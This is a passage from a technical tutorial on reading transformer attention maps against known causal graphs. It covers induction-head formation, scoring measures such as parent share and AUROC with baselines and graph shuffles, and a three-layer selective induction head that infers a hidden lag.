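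Shortly before the sudden change, the first layer favoured all odd lags, although only lag 1 is useful. For two-symbol chains with uniformly random rows, the formula for $g$ gives the same pattern, with values of 0.17, 0, 0.07 and 0 at lags 1 to 4. The even lags cancel, as the grandparent did in the example above, because some tables tend to repeat symbols and others tend to alternate them. So stripes in an intermediate map are not evidence that the data contain longer dependencies.

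The plateau may be partly due to the easy solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains whose symbol frequencies gave no useful information, the models learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why a model can get stuck at such a solution. The paper studies sequences in which each token depends on several predecessors. If a model makes the best possible prediction from the last token alone, its errors average out to zero for every value of that token. If the effect of each weight on the prediction also depends only on that token, the gradient vanishes. The paper proves that this happens in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights. The theorem does not explain how training eventually leaves this solution.

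Another model, with two first-layer heads, was trained on sequences in which each token has parents at lags 1 and 2. Both heads began with flat maps. Later, both attended to lag 1, and the loss stayed on a plateau. Then one head moved to lag 2, and the loss dropped again. A researcher who stopped at the plateau would have found two identical maps and one parent that neither head attended to. Further training fixed this here, so duplicate heads at one checkpoint don't prove that the model will fail to find the other parent.

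### Why the change is abrupt

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reduced the problem for a chain to two main quantities, the first layer's score for the previous token and the second layer's score for matching symbols. Near the flat start, each is almost useless without the other, so the loss barely changes when only one grows.

Two weak statistical effects raise both scores. First, in a random chain, the next symbol is slightly more likely than chance to match the symbol two places before it, so attending to the previous token helps a little even without the second layer. The second effect comes from the first layer's flat averages. A symbol that often follows the current one usually has a copy of the current symbol just before it, so the average stored at its position contains slightly too much of the current symbol. Attention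 that favors matching symbols can benefit from this excess.

Both pushes weaken as the sequence gets longer. The scores grow slowly until they are large enough for softmax to respond strongly, and then the loss falls steeply. To test the explanation, Gibson and colleagues redrew the second-to-last token at random after generating each sequence, which removed the first effect. As predicted, the score for the previous token then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

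The theory also predicts that the time until the change grows roughly as $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$, when the model is trained only on the last prediction. Experiments matched this prediction, but only with simple gradient descent and relative position encodings. Gibson and colleagues say that more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings introduce effects the theory doesn't capture, so the formula can't be used to schedule checkpoints for an ordinary language model.

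### The same first-layer map in a model that memorises

Like Lepage and colleagues, Gibson and colleagues varied the number of transition tables used in training. With 10 symbols, models trained on more than about 94 tables learned to estimate new tables from the sequence. Models trained on fewer tables learned to recognise which known table had produced the sequence, at first from symbol frequencies and later from pairs of neighbouring symbols.

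In that last phase the first layer attended to the previous token, as it does in a model that can handle new tables, so a model can memorise without the flat maps that Lepage and colleagues found. The second layer differed by spreading its attention widely instead of selecting the tokens that had followed the current symbol. A first-layer map that matches the causal graph therefore shows that the model collects parent-child pairs, but not whether it uses them to estimate a new table or to look up an old one.

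Near the dividing line, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Some runs formed an induction head quickly and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, so a single failed run is weak evidence about what a model can learn. Slowing the first layer's learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled the number of tables needed, even with the same architecture, which suggests a race between two solutions. With somewhat more tables than the minimum, models learned the general solution first and later replaced it with memorisation, so the last checkpoint isn't always the best one to examine.

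### Checkpoints of language models

Language models show a similar sudden change, although their training text has no known causal graph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts the 2022 work of Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' ability to learn from context improved sharply in the same period. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step directly into the attention calculation. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

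Attention maps can change suddenly without a sudden change in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples in the critical period were masked. This is compatible with the slow growth of scores that Gibson and colleagues describe, but it doesn't test their mechanism.

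*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found no consistent relationship between when induction heads form and the final validation loss, so forming them earlier isn't necessarily better.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared checkpoints of three open models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. The test sequences contained a random pair of tokens A B and later a second A. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. Each model had at least three induction heads after 6 to 23 billion training tokens. Heads that attend mainly to the first token became common much later. In OLMo, they rose from 7% to 70% of all heads between two neighbouring checkpoints, but these were 147 billion tokens apart, so it is unclear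 how sudden the rise was.

The number of induction heads stayed fairly stable after that, but which heads qualified changed. Of all the heads that qualified either when the first induction heads appeared or at the end of training, only about a third qualified at both times. In OLMo this was because new heads joined. In OLMoE the two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost entirely, falling from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less. Xu also tested groups of former induction heads by removing them. Those that had become attention sinks no longer contributed to the task, but those that now attended to earlier copies of the current token still did.

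## Drawing the maps and scoring them against the true graph

After training, a researcher can compare a model's attention maps with the known graph in six steps:

1. Choose input sequences that follow the training graph but use new transition tables.
2. Run the model on them and save the weights of every head in every layer.
3. Check which axis of the saved tables stands for the attending token.
4. Draw each head's map beside the adjacency matrix of the graph.
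5. Score each map against the graph.
6. Score some simple maps that require no knowledge of the graph, and compare.

The last step is easy to skip, but without it a head that ignores the graph can look moderately successful.

### Saving the weights

In a small model written for the experiment, it is enough to save the output of softmax. For existing models, researchers can use TransformerLens, a software library that records a transformer's internal values. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* shows how to do this with the language model GPT-2. One command runs the model and stores its internal values, and the entry `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds the first layer's attention weights. (The code counts layers from 0.)

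A more general library from the company Hugging Face can compute attention in several ways, but some of the fast methods don't return the weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* lists one that splits the calculation into small blocks to use fast on-chip memory, so the complete table of weights never exists in one place. In the forum thread *Help me understand output_attentions*, a user reports that the code for two fast methods rejects requests for the weights. The "eager" method, which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as a simple matrix multiplication, returns them.

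If the software adds a start token to each sequence, token 1 of the graph sits at position 2 of the map, so the graph's token positions have to shift up by one before scoring.

The first-layer attention map of a disentangled transformer can be drawn from the weights alone, without any input. For their graphs with several parents, Nichani and colleagues took the block of weights that compares positions with positions, applied the mask and softmax, and plotted the result. This is the map for every possible sequence as long as the blocks involving symbols are close to zero, so they also plotted the full matrices.

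### Checking the orientation

In a transposed map, the row for token 1 shows large weights at tokens 2 and 3 if those are its children. A reader who expects the row to show parents would conclude that the model attends to later tokens. When the attending tokens are in the rows, every row sums to 1 and the empty triangle is at the top right. Some plotting functions put row 1 at the bottom, which moves the empty triangle to the bottom right, so it is safer to check the row sums.

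The adjacency matrix needs the same orientation as the map. Cheng and colleagues transpose both. If only one is transposed, every parent gets a weight of exactly 0, because the mask has removed those entries. So a score of exactly 0 is more likely to be a programming error than a finding.

### Choosing what to draw

Averaging attention maps over many sequences suits the first layer in the single-graph task, because each token's parent is always at the same position. Liang and Pan often average a head's map over a batch of examples to show stable routes, and they label the axes by token type. But an average can merge different behaviours. Suppose a head puts all its weight on the parent in half of the sequences and on the first token in the other half. Its average map shows 0.5 on each, the same as a head that always splits its weight equally. Plotting a few individual maps beside the average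 will reveal the difference.

The weights after softmax are the ones that the head uses, so they are the natural choice for a map. The scores before softmax can help when the weights are too small to distinguish by colour. Within a row, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the weights:

$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = \log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}}.$$

Weights of 0.001 and 0.00001 both look black, but their scores differ by 4.6. Scores from different rows aren't comparable, because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the row's weights unchanged.

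All panels should use the same colour scale, from 0 to 1. Scaling each panel by its largest entry gives the same result if the first row is included, because that row always contains a 1. Without that row, the scale can vary between panels, and a nearly flat map may look as sharp as a concentrated one. In long sequences, flat rows look empty on a scale from 0 to 1, since the weights in a flat row at position 1,000 are only 0.001. Late rows may therefore need a separate panel with its own labelled scale.

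Each head should have its own panel, because a combined map can match the graph without showing which head attends to which parent. Nichani and colleagues placed the adjacency matrix on the left and the heads beside it, which made it easy to see that each head had learned a different set of parents. Cheng and colleagues used red for one head and blue for the other in one figure, but combined both heads in another.

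### Scores for a single map

Let $N$ be the set of non-root tokens and $p(i)$ the parent of token $i$. **Parent share** is the average weight that these tokens give to their parents:

$$\text{parent share} = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{i \in N} A_{i,p(i)}.$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1. Researchers use similar scores for other patterns. HeadVis, a tool in the Transformer Circuits Thread (an online series of interpretability research), plots heads by several measures, including an induction score. This is a head's average attention over the token pairs where an induction head should attend when it copies literally.

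A second measure is the proportion of non-root rows whose largest weight is on the parent. It counts these rows equally whether the parent's weight is slightly or much larger than the others, so it is best to report it with parent share.

Row entropy has a maximum of $\log i$ in row $i$, so dividing by $\log i$ makes rows of different lengths comparable. For entropy and the proportion of correct rows, the researcher should score each sequence before averaging. For the head that switches between two tokens, every row has an entropy of 0, but the averaged row has an entropy of 0.69. For parent share, the order makes no difference.

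To compare two heads with maps $A$ and $A'$, one can add up the weight that they place on the same tokens:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{j \le i} \min(A_{ij}, A'_{ij}).$$

An overlap of 1 means the maps agree in every row counted, but the heads may still pass on different information. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares heads by the subspaces their weight matrices span, and provides a reference distribution from random subspaces to show how much similarity to expect by chance.

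The last score compares a map with an expected map $E$:

$$D = \frac{1}{2|N|} \sum_{i \in N} \sum_{j \le i} |A_{ij} - E_{ij}|.$$

The factor of one half makes $D$ the fraction of weight in the wrong place. If $E$ puts a weight of 1 on each parent, $D$ is 1 minus the parent share, so reporting both adds nothing. $D$ becomes useful when $E$ spreads the weight over several tokens.

TransformerLens's `transformer_lens.head_detector` module compares a head's map with any expected pattern, either by absolute differences or by multiplying the two maps entry by entry. It can also leave out the first token, a common attention sink, but on a synthetic graph this can remove real parents.

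### Two heads on the six-token graph

The table below covers the four non-root tokens of the earlier graph, using two invented heads. Each list gives a head's attention weights in order, from token 1 through the attending token.

| Attending token | Parent | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | **0.95**, 0.05 | **0.90**, 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | **0.90**, 0.05, 0.05 | **0.90**, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.45, **0.40**, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.90, **0.033**, 0.033, 0.033 |
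| 5 | 3 | 0.038, 0.038, **0.85**, 0.038, 0.038 | 0.90, 0.025, **0.025**, 0.025, 0.025 |

The bold numbers are the weights on the parents. Head A has a parent share of

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.85}{4} = 0.775,$$

and three of its four rows are correct. In row 4, token 1 narrowly beats the parent.

Head B puts 0.9 on token 1 in every row and spreads the rest evenly. Its parent share is 0.46, and it gets two of four rows right. Uniform attention would score 0.32, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Head B beats this baseline even though its map has nothing to do with the graph. It gets rows 2 and 3 right only because token 1 happens to be their parent.

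Head B looks even better by entropy. Its rows average 0.40, compared with 0.58 for Head A, so its attention is more concentrated. The overlap between the heads is 0.66 because they largely agree in the two rows where attending to token 1 is correct.

Averaging the two maps would hide that one head follows the graph in most rows and the other doesn't follow it at all. In row 5 of the average, token 1 receives 0.47 and the parent 0.44, so Head A's clear success in that row is lost. The averaged map has only two correct rows and a parent share of 0.62.

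### Baselines that expose Head B

A map that puts all its weight on the first token has a parent share of 0.50. Head B scores lower, so this first-token baseline accounts for its whole score. Another check is to score only the rows whose parent is not the first token.

| Map | Parent share | Correct rows | Parent share, rows 4 and 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.775 | 3 of 4 | 0.63 |
| Head B | 0.46 | 2 of 4 | 0.03 |
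| Uniform | 0.32 | ties in every row | 0.23 |
| First token only | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Previous token only | 0.25 | 1 of 4 | 0 |

In rows 4 and 5, Head B does much worse than uniform attention.

A more general test is to score the same map against random graphs. If the true graph gives no higher score than the random ones, the map is no evidence that the head has learned the true graph. In this example every non-root token can have any earlier token as its parent, which allows 24 graphs. Head B scores at least 0.46 on 18 of them and averages 0.49 over all 24. Head A has the same average but scores 0.775 or more on only two graphs. One is the true graph, and the other makes token 1 the parent of token 4.

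A stricter shuffle keeps each token's number of children. This matters because token 1 has two children, so any head that attends to it has an advantage on the true graph. Four graphs, including the true one, give every token the same number of children as the true graph does. Head B scores between 0.46 and 0.47 on all four. Head A scores 0.775 on the true graph and between 0.28 and 0.58 on the other three.

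*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) used both kinds of shuffle when comparing models of gene activity with known regulatory networks. It used 1,000 random relabellings and 200 shuffles that preserve the number of connections. A random graph is also a useful control when researchers change a model's attention instead of reading it. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) used a learned causal graph to bias the attention of a frozen model for tabular data. This slightly improved the model's predictions when the test data differed from the training data, while a random graph did not improve them.

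With six tokens, shuffling can provide only weak evidence. One graph in 24 would match even a perfect map's score, and 2 in 24 (8%) match or beat Head A's score. With twenty tokens, there are far more alternative graphs, and the researcher can sample a thousand of them at random.

Head A should also be compared with heads that always attend at a fixed lag, meaning a set number of places back. Tokens 3, 4 and 5 all have their parent two places back, so a head with a lag of two would get those three rows right. Row 2 has no token that far back, so suppose the head divides its weight equally there. Its parent share would be 0.875, which is higher than Head A's. Shuffled graphs would not expose this head, because its map does fit the true graph better than the shuffled ones. A researcher should therefore score every fixed lag and report the best one. If a fixed lag does nearly as well as the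 trained head, the graph is too regular for the test. Training a second model on a graph with other lags will then show whether the map changes with the graph.

The uniform baseline depends on the mask. Cheng and colleagues don't let a token attend to itself, so a uniform row has weights of $1/(i-1)$ instead of $1/i$. On the six-token graph, this raises the uniform parent share from 0.32 to 0.52. Token 2 can then attend only to token 1, so its row should be left out because every head must score perfectly on it.

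### Turning a map into a graph

Parent share ignores root tokens, so it doesn't penalise a head for finding parents that don't exist. Counting every attention weight above a threshold as an edge can bring root tokens into the score. *FoundCause* (2026), which presents a causal discovery model, uses several standard measures to compare a predicted graph with the true one. Precision is the fraction of predicted edges that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true edges that are predicted. Structural Hamming distance counts the missing, extra and reversed edges.

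Suppose the threshold is 0.5, Head A's row for token 6 is flat, and Head B again puts 0.9 on token 1 in that row. Head A then gives three edges, all correct, and misses one, so its precision is 1, its recall 0.75 and its distance from the true graph 1. Head B gives five edges, two of them correct, so its precision is 0.4, its recall 0.5 and its distance 5. The threshold discards some information, such as Head A's weight of 0.40 on the parent of token 4. A threshold of 0.35 would include that edge, but also a false one.

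The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a larger weight than a randomly chosen pair without an edge, with ties counting half. Guessing usually gives about 0.5, and the single-cell paper describes values of 0.48 to 0.53 as near-random.

An AUROC of 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a causal attention map. *FoundCause* calculates AUROC over all ordered pairs of different variables, which makes sense when the direction of each edge is unknown. In a causal attention map, however, every masked pair has a weight of 0 and is trivially ranked correctly. Uniform attention also has larger weights in rows near the start of the sequence, where the six-token graph has most of its edges. It therefore gets an AUROC of 0.93 on this graph, compared with 0.99 for Head A and 0.87 for Head B.

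This can be fixed by comparing each parent only with the other earlier tokens in its own row, then averaging the row scores. Row 2 drops out because it has only one candidate. Uniform attention now scores 0.50, Head B 0.53 and Head A 0.83.

Even a well-designed score evaluates only the attention map. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* found that raw attention was a poor guide to deep transformers. When the researchers instead traced predictions back to the inputs, deeper models recovered the graph more accurately in nonlinear and long-range settings. A low parent share in a deep model is therefore weak evidence that the model has missed the parents.

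### A pseudo attention map for the second layer

The adjacency matrix is the wrong target for the second layer because the correct positions change with every sequence. A researcher can calculate them from the sequence.

In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) draw attention maps for two-layer models trained on chains built from two symbols, where each token depends on the previous one, two or three tokens. For a given sequence, they also construct a "pseudo attention map", which marks the tokens that an ideal counting method would use. With three parents per token, these are the tokens that follow an earlier copy of the last three symbols. They plot the trained model's second-layer map, the pseudo attention map and the absolute difference between the two for three randomly chosen sequences of each kind, without averaging the maps.

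For the six-token sequence A, B, B, C, A, B from earlier, the pseudo attention row for token 6 is (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Compared with this row, the constructed model with $\beta_2 = 5$ puts about 5% of its attention in the wrong place, mostly on token 6 itself. If no earlier parent matches the last token, the count has a denominator of 0 and the row has no target, so it should be left out of the score.

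Ekbote and colleagues average the first layer's map over several sequences and don't construct a pseudo attention map for it. A target for that layer would require more than the list of parents. In their written solution for three parents, a single head attends to the tokens one, two and three places back with weights of 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69. The unequal weights let later steps identify which symbol came from which position. In the trained model's first layer, the weights similarly grew over the first three lags and then dropped to zero.

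If a researcher expected each parent to receive one third of the weight, $D$ would treat 36% of the written solution's attention as misplaced, even though that solution can represent the counting method. The expected map therefore has to come from a worked-out algorithm, and another algorithm for the same task may have a different map.

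## Reading three layers when the parent must be inferred

In the fixed-graph task, the parents never change, so a model can store them in its first-layer weights. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo and colleagues removed that option by varying the parents and keeping one transition table for all sequences, the reverse of Nichani and colleagues' setup. A model can memorise the table, but it has to infer from each sequence which earlier token is the parent. Their solution takes three layers, and each layer's attention map has to be read differently.

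### Sequences with a hidden lag

The sequences are interleaved Markov chains. With a lag of 3, token 4 depends on token 1, token 5 on token 2 and token 6 on token 3. Tokens 1, 4, 7 and 10 form one chain, and the remaining tokens form two more. All the chains use the same table $\pi$.

For each sequence, D'Angelo and colleagues pick a lag at random from a short list, such as 1, 2 and 3. They draw the first tokens independently from the stationary distribution, as many as the longest lag on the list. They sample each later token from the row of $\pi$ for the token at the chosen lag before it. The model never receives the lag.

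The best possible prediction is a Bayesian model average, which computes how probable the whole sequence is under each lag and uses the results to weight the lags' predictions. In a long sequence nearly all the weight goes to one lag, so simply picking the most likely lag works about as well. D'Angelo and colleagues compare their models with both methods. A model could also ignore the lags and count which symbol follows each run of three. But with five symbols there are 625 combinations of a run and the next symbol, far too many to estimate from a sequence of 128 tokens.

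A small example will show what each layer does. It has four symbols, and each has a favoured successor: B after A, C after B, and A after either C or D. The favoured successor has a probability of 0.4 and every other symbol 0.2. The possible lags are 1, 2 and 3, and this sequence of ten tokens has a lag of 1:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
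| Symbol | A | D | C | A | B | C | D | A | B | C |

The first three tokens are independent, so only tokens 4 to 10 contain evidence about the lag. Of these seven tokens, six are the favoured successor of the token one place back, two are the favoured successor of the token two places back, and none is the favoured successor of the token three places back. Each favoured transition doubles the probability of the sequence under that lag, so the odds for lags 1, 2 and 3 are $2^6 : 2^2 : 1$, which gives Bayesian weights of 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01.

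### Layer 1 weighs every candidate

D'Angelo and colleagues wrote down weights for a disentangled transformer that solves the task. In the first layer, the score between token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is the logarithm of $\pi(s_i \mid s_j)$, the probability that $s_i$ follows $s_j$. The layer adds a large constant to this score if $j$ is at one of the possible lags and subtracts the constant otherwise. Softmax undoes the logarithm, and the constant cancels among the candidates. If $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of possible lags, the weight on the token $k$ places back is

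$$e_{i,k} = A^{(1)}_{i,\,i-k} = \frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_{i-k})}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{K}} \pi(s_i \mid s_{i-m})}.$$

All other positions get almost no attention. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* uses the same first layer for a related task and interprets the weight on lag $k$ as the probability that this lag produced token $i$, judged from that token alone and with all lags equally likely beforehand.

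For the ten-token sequence, the first layer gives these weights:

| Attending token | Symbol | One back | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | D | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9 | B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

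Row 7 is flat across the three candidates because no token has D as its favoured successor, so D gives no information about the lag. Rows 4 and 8 don't distinguish lag 1 from lag 2. The true lag stands out clearly only in the average over many rows.

The parent share of this map is 0.45, although the layer is working as intended. Dividing the weight equally among the three candidates would give 0.33, and dividing it equally among all visible tokens would give 0.16. The share can be close to 1 here only if the transitions are nearly deterministic. The right target for this layer is the table of $e_{i,k}$, which a researcher can calculate from the sequence and $\pi$, then compare with the map using the measure $D$ from the previous section.

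Unlike in the fixed-graph task, the first layer's attention here also depends on the symbols. Averaging the attention map over many sequences blurs it into one stripe for each possible lag. The stripes confirm that the model has learned which lags occur in training, but averaging hides the differences between rows that make selection possible.

### Layer 2 gathers the evidence

After the first layer, each position holds only the evidence from its own token. To predict token 11, the model has to combine the evidence from tokens 4 to 10 at position 10.

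The difficulty is that the first layer stores its attention weights by position rather than by lag. Every token's vector includes a block of $T$ numbers with a single 1 marking the token's position. When the first layer averages these blocks, it produces a copy of its attention weights, with each weight in the slot of the token that received it. Token 10 therefore stores its evidence for lag 2 in slot 8, and token 9 stores its evidence for lag 1 in the same slot. A head that averaged tokens 9 and 10 would mix the two, and no later layer could separate them.

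The construction avoids this by giving the second layer as many heads as there are lags. With lags 1, 2 and 3, each head attends to every third token and ignores the first three. In row 10 the heads divide the work like this:

| Head | Tokens it attends to | Slots filled by each token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 7, 4 | 9–7, 6–4, 3–1 |
| 2 | 9, 6 | 8–6, 5–3 |
| 3 | 8, 5 | 7–5, 4–2 |

No head fills a slot twice. In head 1, slots 9, 6 and 3 contain the evidence for lag 1, slots 8, 5 and 2 the evidence for lag 2, and the rest the evidence for lag 3. The third layer can recover the total for one lag by adding up every third slot.

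These maps are the same for every sequence and consist of diagonal stripes three places apart. The spacing comes from the number of possible lags, so it is 3 whatever the sequence's lag. A reader looking for parents would see head 1 attending three and six places back and might infer a lag of 3, even for a sequence with a lag of 1 or 2. Because the maps don't vary with the lag, parent share is meaningless for this layer.

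A single head with this pattern would still work, but it would leave most of the data unused. Head 1 alone provides evidence only at tokens 10, 7 and 4. The averages for the three lags are then 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, so the true lag still leads, but by a smaller margin. In a sequence of 128 tokens with three lags, one such head uses 42 of the 125 informative tokens.

### Layer 3 selects a lag

The third layer turns the averages into attention weights. Let $k_{\max}$ be the longest possible lag and

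$$\bar e_k = \frac{1}{T-k_{\max}} \sum_{i=k_{\max}+1}^{T} e_{i,k}$$

the average evidence for lag $k$. In a long sequence, the weights in the last row are

$$A^{(3)}_{T,\,T-k+1} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \bar e_k)}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{K}} \exp(\beta\, \bar e_m)} \quad \text{for } k \in \mathcal{K},$$

and 0 at every other position. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the layer chooses. (In short sequences the construction gives slightly different weights, because it averages within each head first and the heads cover unequal numbers of tokens. In the example this doesn't change the averages to two decimals.)

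With average evidence of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and $\beta = 5$, the weights are about 0.54 for lag 1, 0.26 for lag 2 and 0.20 for lag 3. With $\beta = 100$, the value D'Angelo and colleagues use in their construction, lag 1 gets almost all the weight. The head copies the symbols of the selected tokens, and the output matrix, which contains $\pi$, converts them into a prediction. The model gives A a probability of 0.31 at $\beta = 5$ and 0.40, the true probability, at $\beta = 100$.

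Neither setting reproduces the Bayesian weights of 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01. A $\beta$ of about 20 would come close for this sequence, but not for a longer one. Bayesian weights become more extreme as evidence accumulates, while an average stays about the same, so one fixed $\beta$ can't match them at every length. A large $\beta$ makes the model pick the leading lag, which is a good approximation once the sequence is long enough to leave little doubt. D'Angelo and colleagues report that trained models also learned large values of $\beta$.

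They call the whole circuit a selective induction head. It compares the evidence for several learned rules and chooses one to find the token it copies, whereas an ordinary induction head always uses the same rule. The name is a little misleading, because the circuit spans three layers and the head in the last layer only makes the final choice.

Selection is reliable only if the true lag has the highest average evidence in the long run. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that no other lag can have higher expected evidence when there are two possible lags, or when the tokens at the candidate positions are independent. They leave the general case open. In simulations with 12 lags, 1,000 random tables and 1,000 sequences for each combination, the true lag always had the highest average evidence. The claim that the circuit converges to the maximum likelihood choice therefore rests partly on simulation.

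The two methods also treat rare transitions differently. If a sequence contains a transition that is nearly impossible under lag 2, a likelihood calculation rules out lag 2 almost at once. In the average, the same transition lowers only one term out of many.

### Reading the third layer one place off

The third layer's row for token 10 shows which tokens the model attends to when predicting token 11. If the lag is $k$, the parent of token 11 is at position $11-k$, so the candidates for lags of 1, 2 and 3 are tokens 10, 9 and 8. In general, the candidates for row $T$ are at $T-k+1$. Using $T-k$ instead would give tokens 9, 8 and 7, which are off by one.

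The mistake is easy to make because $i-k$ is correct for the first layer, where each token weighs its own possible parents:

| Lag | Layer 1, row 10 (parent of token 10) | Layer 3, row 10 (parent of token 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | token 9 | token 10 |
| 2 | token 8 | token 9 |
| 3 | token 7 | token 8 |

Suppose the true lag is 2 and the third layer puts all its weight on token 9. A reader who misaligns the map by using $T-k$ would conclude that the model mistakenly chose lag 1. If the true lag is 1, every token should attend to itself, because the current token is the parent of the next one. The correct map therefore looks like that of a diagonal head. A model that selects perfectly would get a parent share of 0 in every case if it were scored against $T-k$.

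The score for the third layer uses $A_{i,p(i+1)}$, the weight that token $i$ gives to the parent of token $i+1$, in place of $A_{i,p(i)}$. It is best to test the script on one sequence with a known lag of 1 and another with a known lag of 2 before trusting any result.

### What the trained models learned

D'Angelo and colleagues trained three-layer transformers, both standard and disentangled, on sequences of 128 tokens with an alphabet of five symbols. (Other alphabet sizes made no difference.) Each training step used 256 new sequences. They measured how far the predicted distribution for the next token was from the true one at each point in the sequence, and used four sets of lags:

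| Possible lags | Why they chose it | Second-layer heads in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | the basic case | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | more lags | 5 |
| 1, 3, 4 | a gap in the list | 4 |
| 1, 3 | only two lags | 1 |

The third set needs four heads for three lags because lags 3 and 4 differ by one. Two consecutive tokens would still put evidence for different lags in the same slot, and the construction must skip as many tokens as if lag 2 were also possible.

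Two lags are a special case because softmax over two candidates depends only on the difference between their scores. In the construction, one part of the past contributes to the first lag's score and the rest contributes to the second's. Each contribution is the evidence for that lag minus the evidence for the other, so every informative token counts towards the difference even though the second layer has only one head.

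With these numbers of heads, the construction and both kinds of trained transformer performed as well as picking the most likely lag. With two lags, the trained models came closer to the Bayesian average in short sequences, where averaging over the lags still improves predictions.

With five possible lags, performance improved as the second layer gained heads, up to five. Adding more heads did not help, as one would expect if five are enough to collect all the evidence.

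### Whether the task needs three layers

D'Angelo and colleagues tried four two-layer models on lags 1, 2 and 3, with either one or three heads in each layer, and none solved the task. Adding layers beyond the third didn't help either. These results fit the division of labour in the construction, but four failed designs don't prove that no two-layer transformer could succeed.

Two layers are sometimes enough to infer a parent. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this to be the case when models saw several short example sequences that all followed the same randomly drawn tree, then made predictions in a new sequence. In their construction, each first-layer head copies the token at one position from one of the earlier examples. With ten examples and ten heads, the vector for position 7 then contains all ten earlier values of token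 7. The second layer compares these with the ten earlier values of each candidate parent and adds up the log transition probabilities. Softmax turns the totals into exact Bayesian weights.

Wei and colleagues can line up all the observations of one pair of positions before making any comparison, so a single attention score does both the comparing and the adding. In a sequence with a hidden lag, however, the comparisons take place at different positions, so the construction needs another layer to collect them.

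The second-layer maps of their trained models also matched the true parents, in the same row as the token being predicted. No shift by one is needed, because row $h$ represents the predicted token $h$, not the token before it. Three of the ten first-layer heads lacked the copying pattern. Wei and colleagues call these heads degenerate but don't say what, if anything, they contribute.

Other kinds of hidden structure may also require more depth. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) used sequences in which each of 16 labels stands for a pair of hidden values, with the labels reassigned for every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer models lost 0.13 to 0.14 bits per prediction compared with a predictor with full information, slightly worse than a Bayesian method that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models lost 0.04 bits, close to the best possible result, but they also had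 more training, so depth may not explain all of the improvement.

### The uninterpreted second layer

D'Angelo and colleagues trained a standard transformer and a disentangled transformer on lags 3, 5 and 7, then compared their attention maps with those of the construction on a sequence with a lag of 3. The first-layer and third-layer maps were nearly identical across all three. The first-layer weights followed the transition table, even in the standard transformer, which has no separate block for it.

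They also gave models trained on lags 1, 2 and 3 one sequence with each lag. The third layer's stripe moved to the correct position each time. This is stronger evidence of selection than any single map, because a head with a fixed lag could match only one of the three sequences.

The second layer is harder to assess. The main text says the trained models learned a slightly different structure there, though with clear diagonals like those in the construction. The caption of the same figure instead describes the first and second layers as highly similar. Both descriptions rest on comparing the maps by eye. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that there are many valid ways to divide the past among heads, and that training need not find the one they constructed. Since all the models predicted equally well, the difference in the maps isn't a sign of failure.

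That explanation covers only models with enough heads. When D'Angelo and colleagues gave the second layer a single head, the trained models predicted better than the matching one-head construction, so they must have used evidence that the construction discards. With five possible lags and only one, two or three heads, the first layer still weighed the candidates and the third still selected one. The second layer seemed to fit evidence from more tokens into the same vector without corrupting it, by a method that the researchers "could not yet interpret".

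The construction also uses much larger vectors than a standard transformer needs. For 128 tokens, five symbols and three lags, its vectors start at 133 numbers and grow to 2,128, while a standard transformer reached the same performance with vectors of 64 numbers. Sixty-four numbers are too few to have a separate one for each of the 128 positions, so the standard transformer must store the evidence more compactly, even when it has as many heads as the construction.

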